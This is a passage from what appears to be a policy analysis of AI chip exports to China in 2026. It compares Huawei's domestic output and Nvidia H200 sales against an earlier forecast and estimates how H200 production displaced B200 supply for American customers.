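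Grunewald's forecast of the total computing power China would acquire may still turn out right. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's Chinese-made chips to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output implies about 885,000, partly because half of Huawei's chips use other memory. Adding 60,000 H200s and the smuggled and foreign-made chips Grunewald expected brings the total to almost 1.1 million, within his range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. But H200s would supply about 6 per cent of that total instead of the 60 per cent he expected. An analyst who checked only the total would miss that most of the computing power had come from Huawei.

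American customers may have lost more computing power than China gained. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which are more powerful, because both chips use the same type of memory. On that basis, Nvidia's other customers would have waited longer for almost 190,000 B200s. This assumes that memory makers could not increase their output, which was nearly true in 2026. The Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

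Few H200s have been delivered, so withdrawing their licences, as in the strict scenario, would take little computing power from China while Beijing keeps most of the chips out. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would add about a fifth to the computing power Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.
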